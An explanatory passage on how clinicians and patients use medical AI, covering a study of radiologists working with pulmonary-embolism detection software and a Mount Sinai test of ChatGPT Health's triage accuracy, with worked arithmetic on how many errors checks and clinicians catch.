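A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It can cause sudden breathlessness and death, but the blood thinners that treat it can cause dangerous bleeding. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied what happened after a large US hospital system gave its radiologists software that checks scans for these clots.

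When the software detects a clot, it shows an orange alert and a picture of the suspicious area. On average, the radiologists agreed with the software 84% of the time when it reported a clot and 97% of the time when it didn't. They rejected about 30% of its reported clots in the first year but about 12% by the second.

This change is hard to interpret. The radiologists may have learned from later results that the software was usually right, or they may have developed automation bias. Fear of a lawsuit could also have made them less willing to reject an alert. The share of all scans on which they diagnosed a clot barely changed, from 10.1% before the software to 10.3% after it.

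Some radiologists rejected half of the software's alerts for clots, and others accepted almost all of them. Radiologists who opened the preview most often and those who opened it least both agreed with the software about 81% of the time, and those in between agreed 91% of the time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who opened it most were examining the evidence and finding mistakes, while those who opened it least were ignoring the evidence. A count of rejected alerts would not distinguish these two groups.

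About 7% of patients had a repeat scan within 30 days if the radiologist and the software had disagreed, compared with just under 4% if they had agreed. The disagreement may not have caused the extra scans, because difficult cases are more likely to lead to both disagreement and repeat scans.

The repeat scans give some idea of who was right:

| First scan | Both saw a clot on the repeat scan | Neither did | Only the radiologist did |
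|---|---|---|---|
| Only the software saw a clot | 31% | 65% | 4% |
| Only the radiologist saw a clot | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| Both saw a clot | 36% | Not given here | Not given here |

The last row shows why the others are hard to interpret. Even when the radiologist and the software both saw a clot on the first scan, they both saw one again on only 36% of repeat scans, perhaps because treatment had dissolved the clot. So if only the radiologist saw a clot on the first scan, and neither saw one on the repeat, the radiologist may still have been right.

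The groups are also very small, since the percentages in the first row fit 26 patients and those in the second fit 48. About 19 in 20 of the patients whose radiologist rejected the clot flagged by the software had no repeat scan at that hospital system within a month. Some may have recovered because there was no clot, while others may have died or gone elsewhere for care.

Death rates stayed roughly the same after the software arrived, but this is weak evidence of how the disagreements affected patients. Radiologists rejected a reported clot on only 1.7% of scans. If those rejections had raised the death rate among the affected patients by 10 percentage points, the rate for all patients would have risen by less than 0.2 points, which other changes at the hospitals could easily have hidden.

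### When the patient gets the advice directly

A patient at home has no radiologist or clinical officer to judge the software's advice. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an early independent test of ChatGPT Health, published in February 2026. The researchers wrote 60 cases from 21 medical specialties, and three physicians decided how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers ran each case under 16 conditions, for 960 responses in total. The conditions varied factors such as the patient's race, whether the patient had insurance, and whether someone played down the symptoms.

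ChatGPT Health advised less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of the emergencies, and more urgent care than necessary in about 65% of the non-urgent cases. It did well with textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, and worse when the danger was less obvious.

In one of the failures, which involved asthma, ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait. A check against the record would probably have missed this, because the facts about the patient could all have been correct. A better check would compare the assistant's advice with its own explanation, and block advice to wait if the explanation describes a patient struggling to breathe.

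Automatic referrals can also fail for the patients who need them most. ChatGPT Health was supposed to direct people at high risk of suicide to a crisis line, but the researchers found that it did so more reliably in some lower-risk cases than when people described how they planned to harm themselves.

The test doesn't show how often real users get bad advice. The 960 responses came from only 60 cases, so one difficult emergency could produce up to 16 failures. Real patients also have different problems from those in a test designed to cover every level of urgency. In a conversation, the assistant may ask another question, and the patient may mention something that changes the answer. OpenAI has updated its products since February, so the same test might give different results today.

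Still, the two kinds of error would affect very different numbers of people. Suppose 1,000 users include 20 with emergencies and 500 with non-urgent problems. At the test's error rates, about 10 people with emergencies would get advice that wasn't urgent enough, and 325 with non-urgent problems would get advice that was too urgent. Making the assistant more cautious would help some of the 10 but add to the 325, and staff at a doctor's office can't easily tell the two groups apart in the waiting room.

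Patients may also ignore good advice. Penda's clinicians were trained, had the patient in front of them and had to acknowledge every red alert, yet they initially ended more than a third of visits with a red alert unresolved. A patient who receives a warning at home has no coach and can close the app.

In the earlier example of 1,000 suggestions, the check flagged 40 of the 50 wrong ones, and clinicians caught 28 of those errors. That assumed every patient with a warning saw a clinician. If only 60% did, clinicians would catch about 17. A more sensitive check could lead to even fewer errors being caught. If it flagged 45 of the wrong suggestions, but its extra false alarms meant that only 40% of patients with a warning saw a clinician, clinicians would catch about 13.
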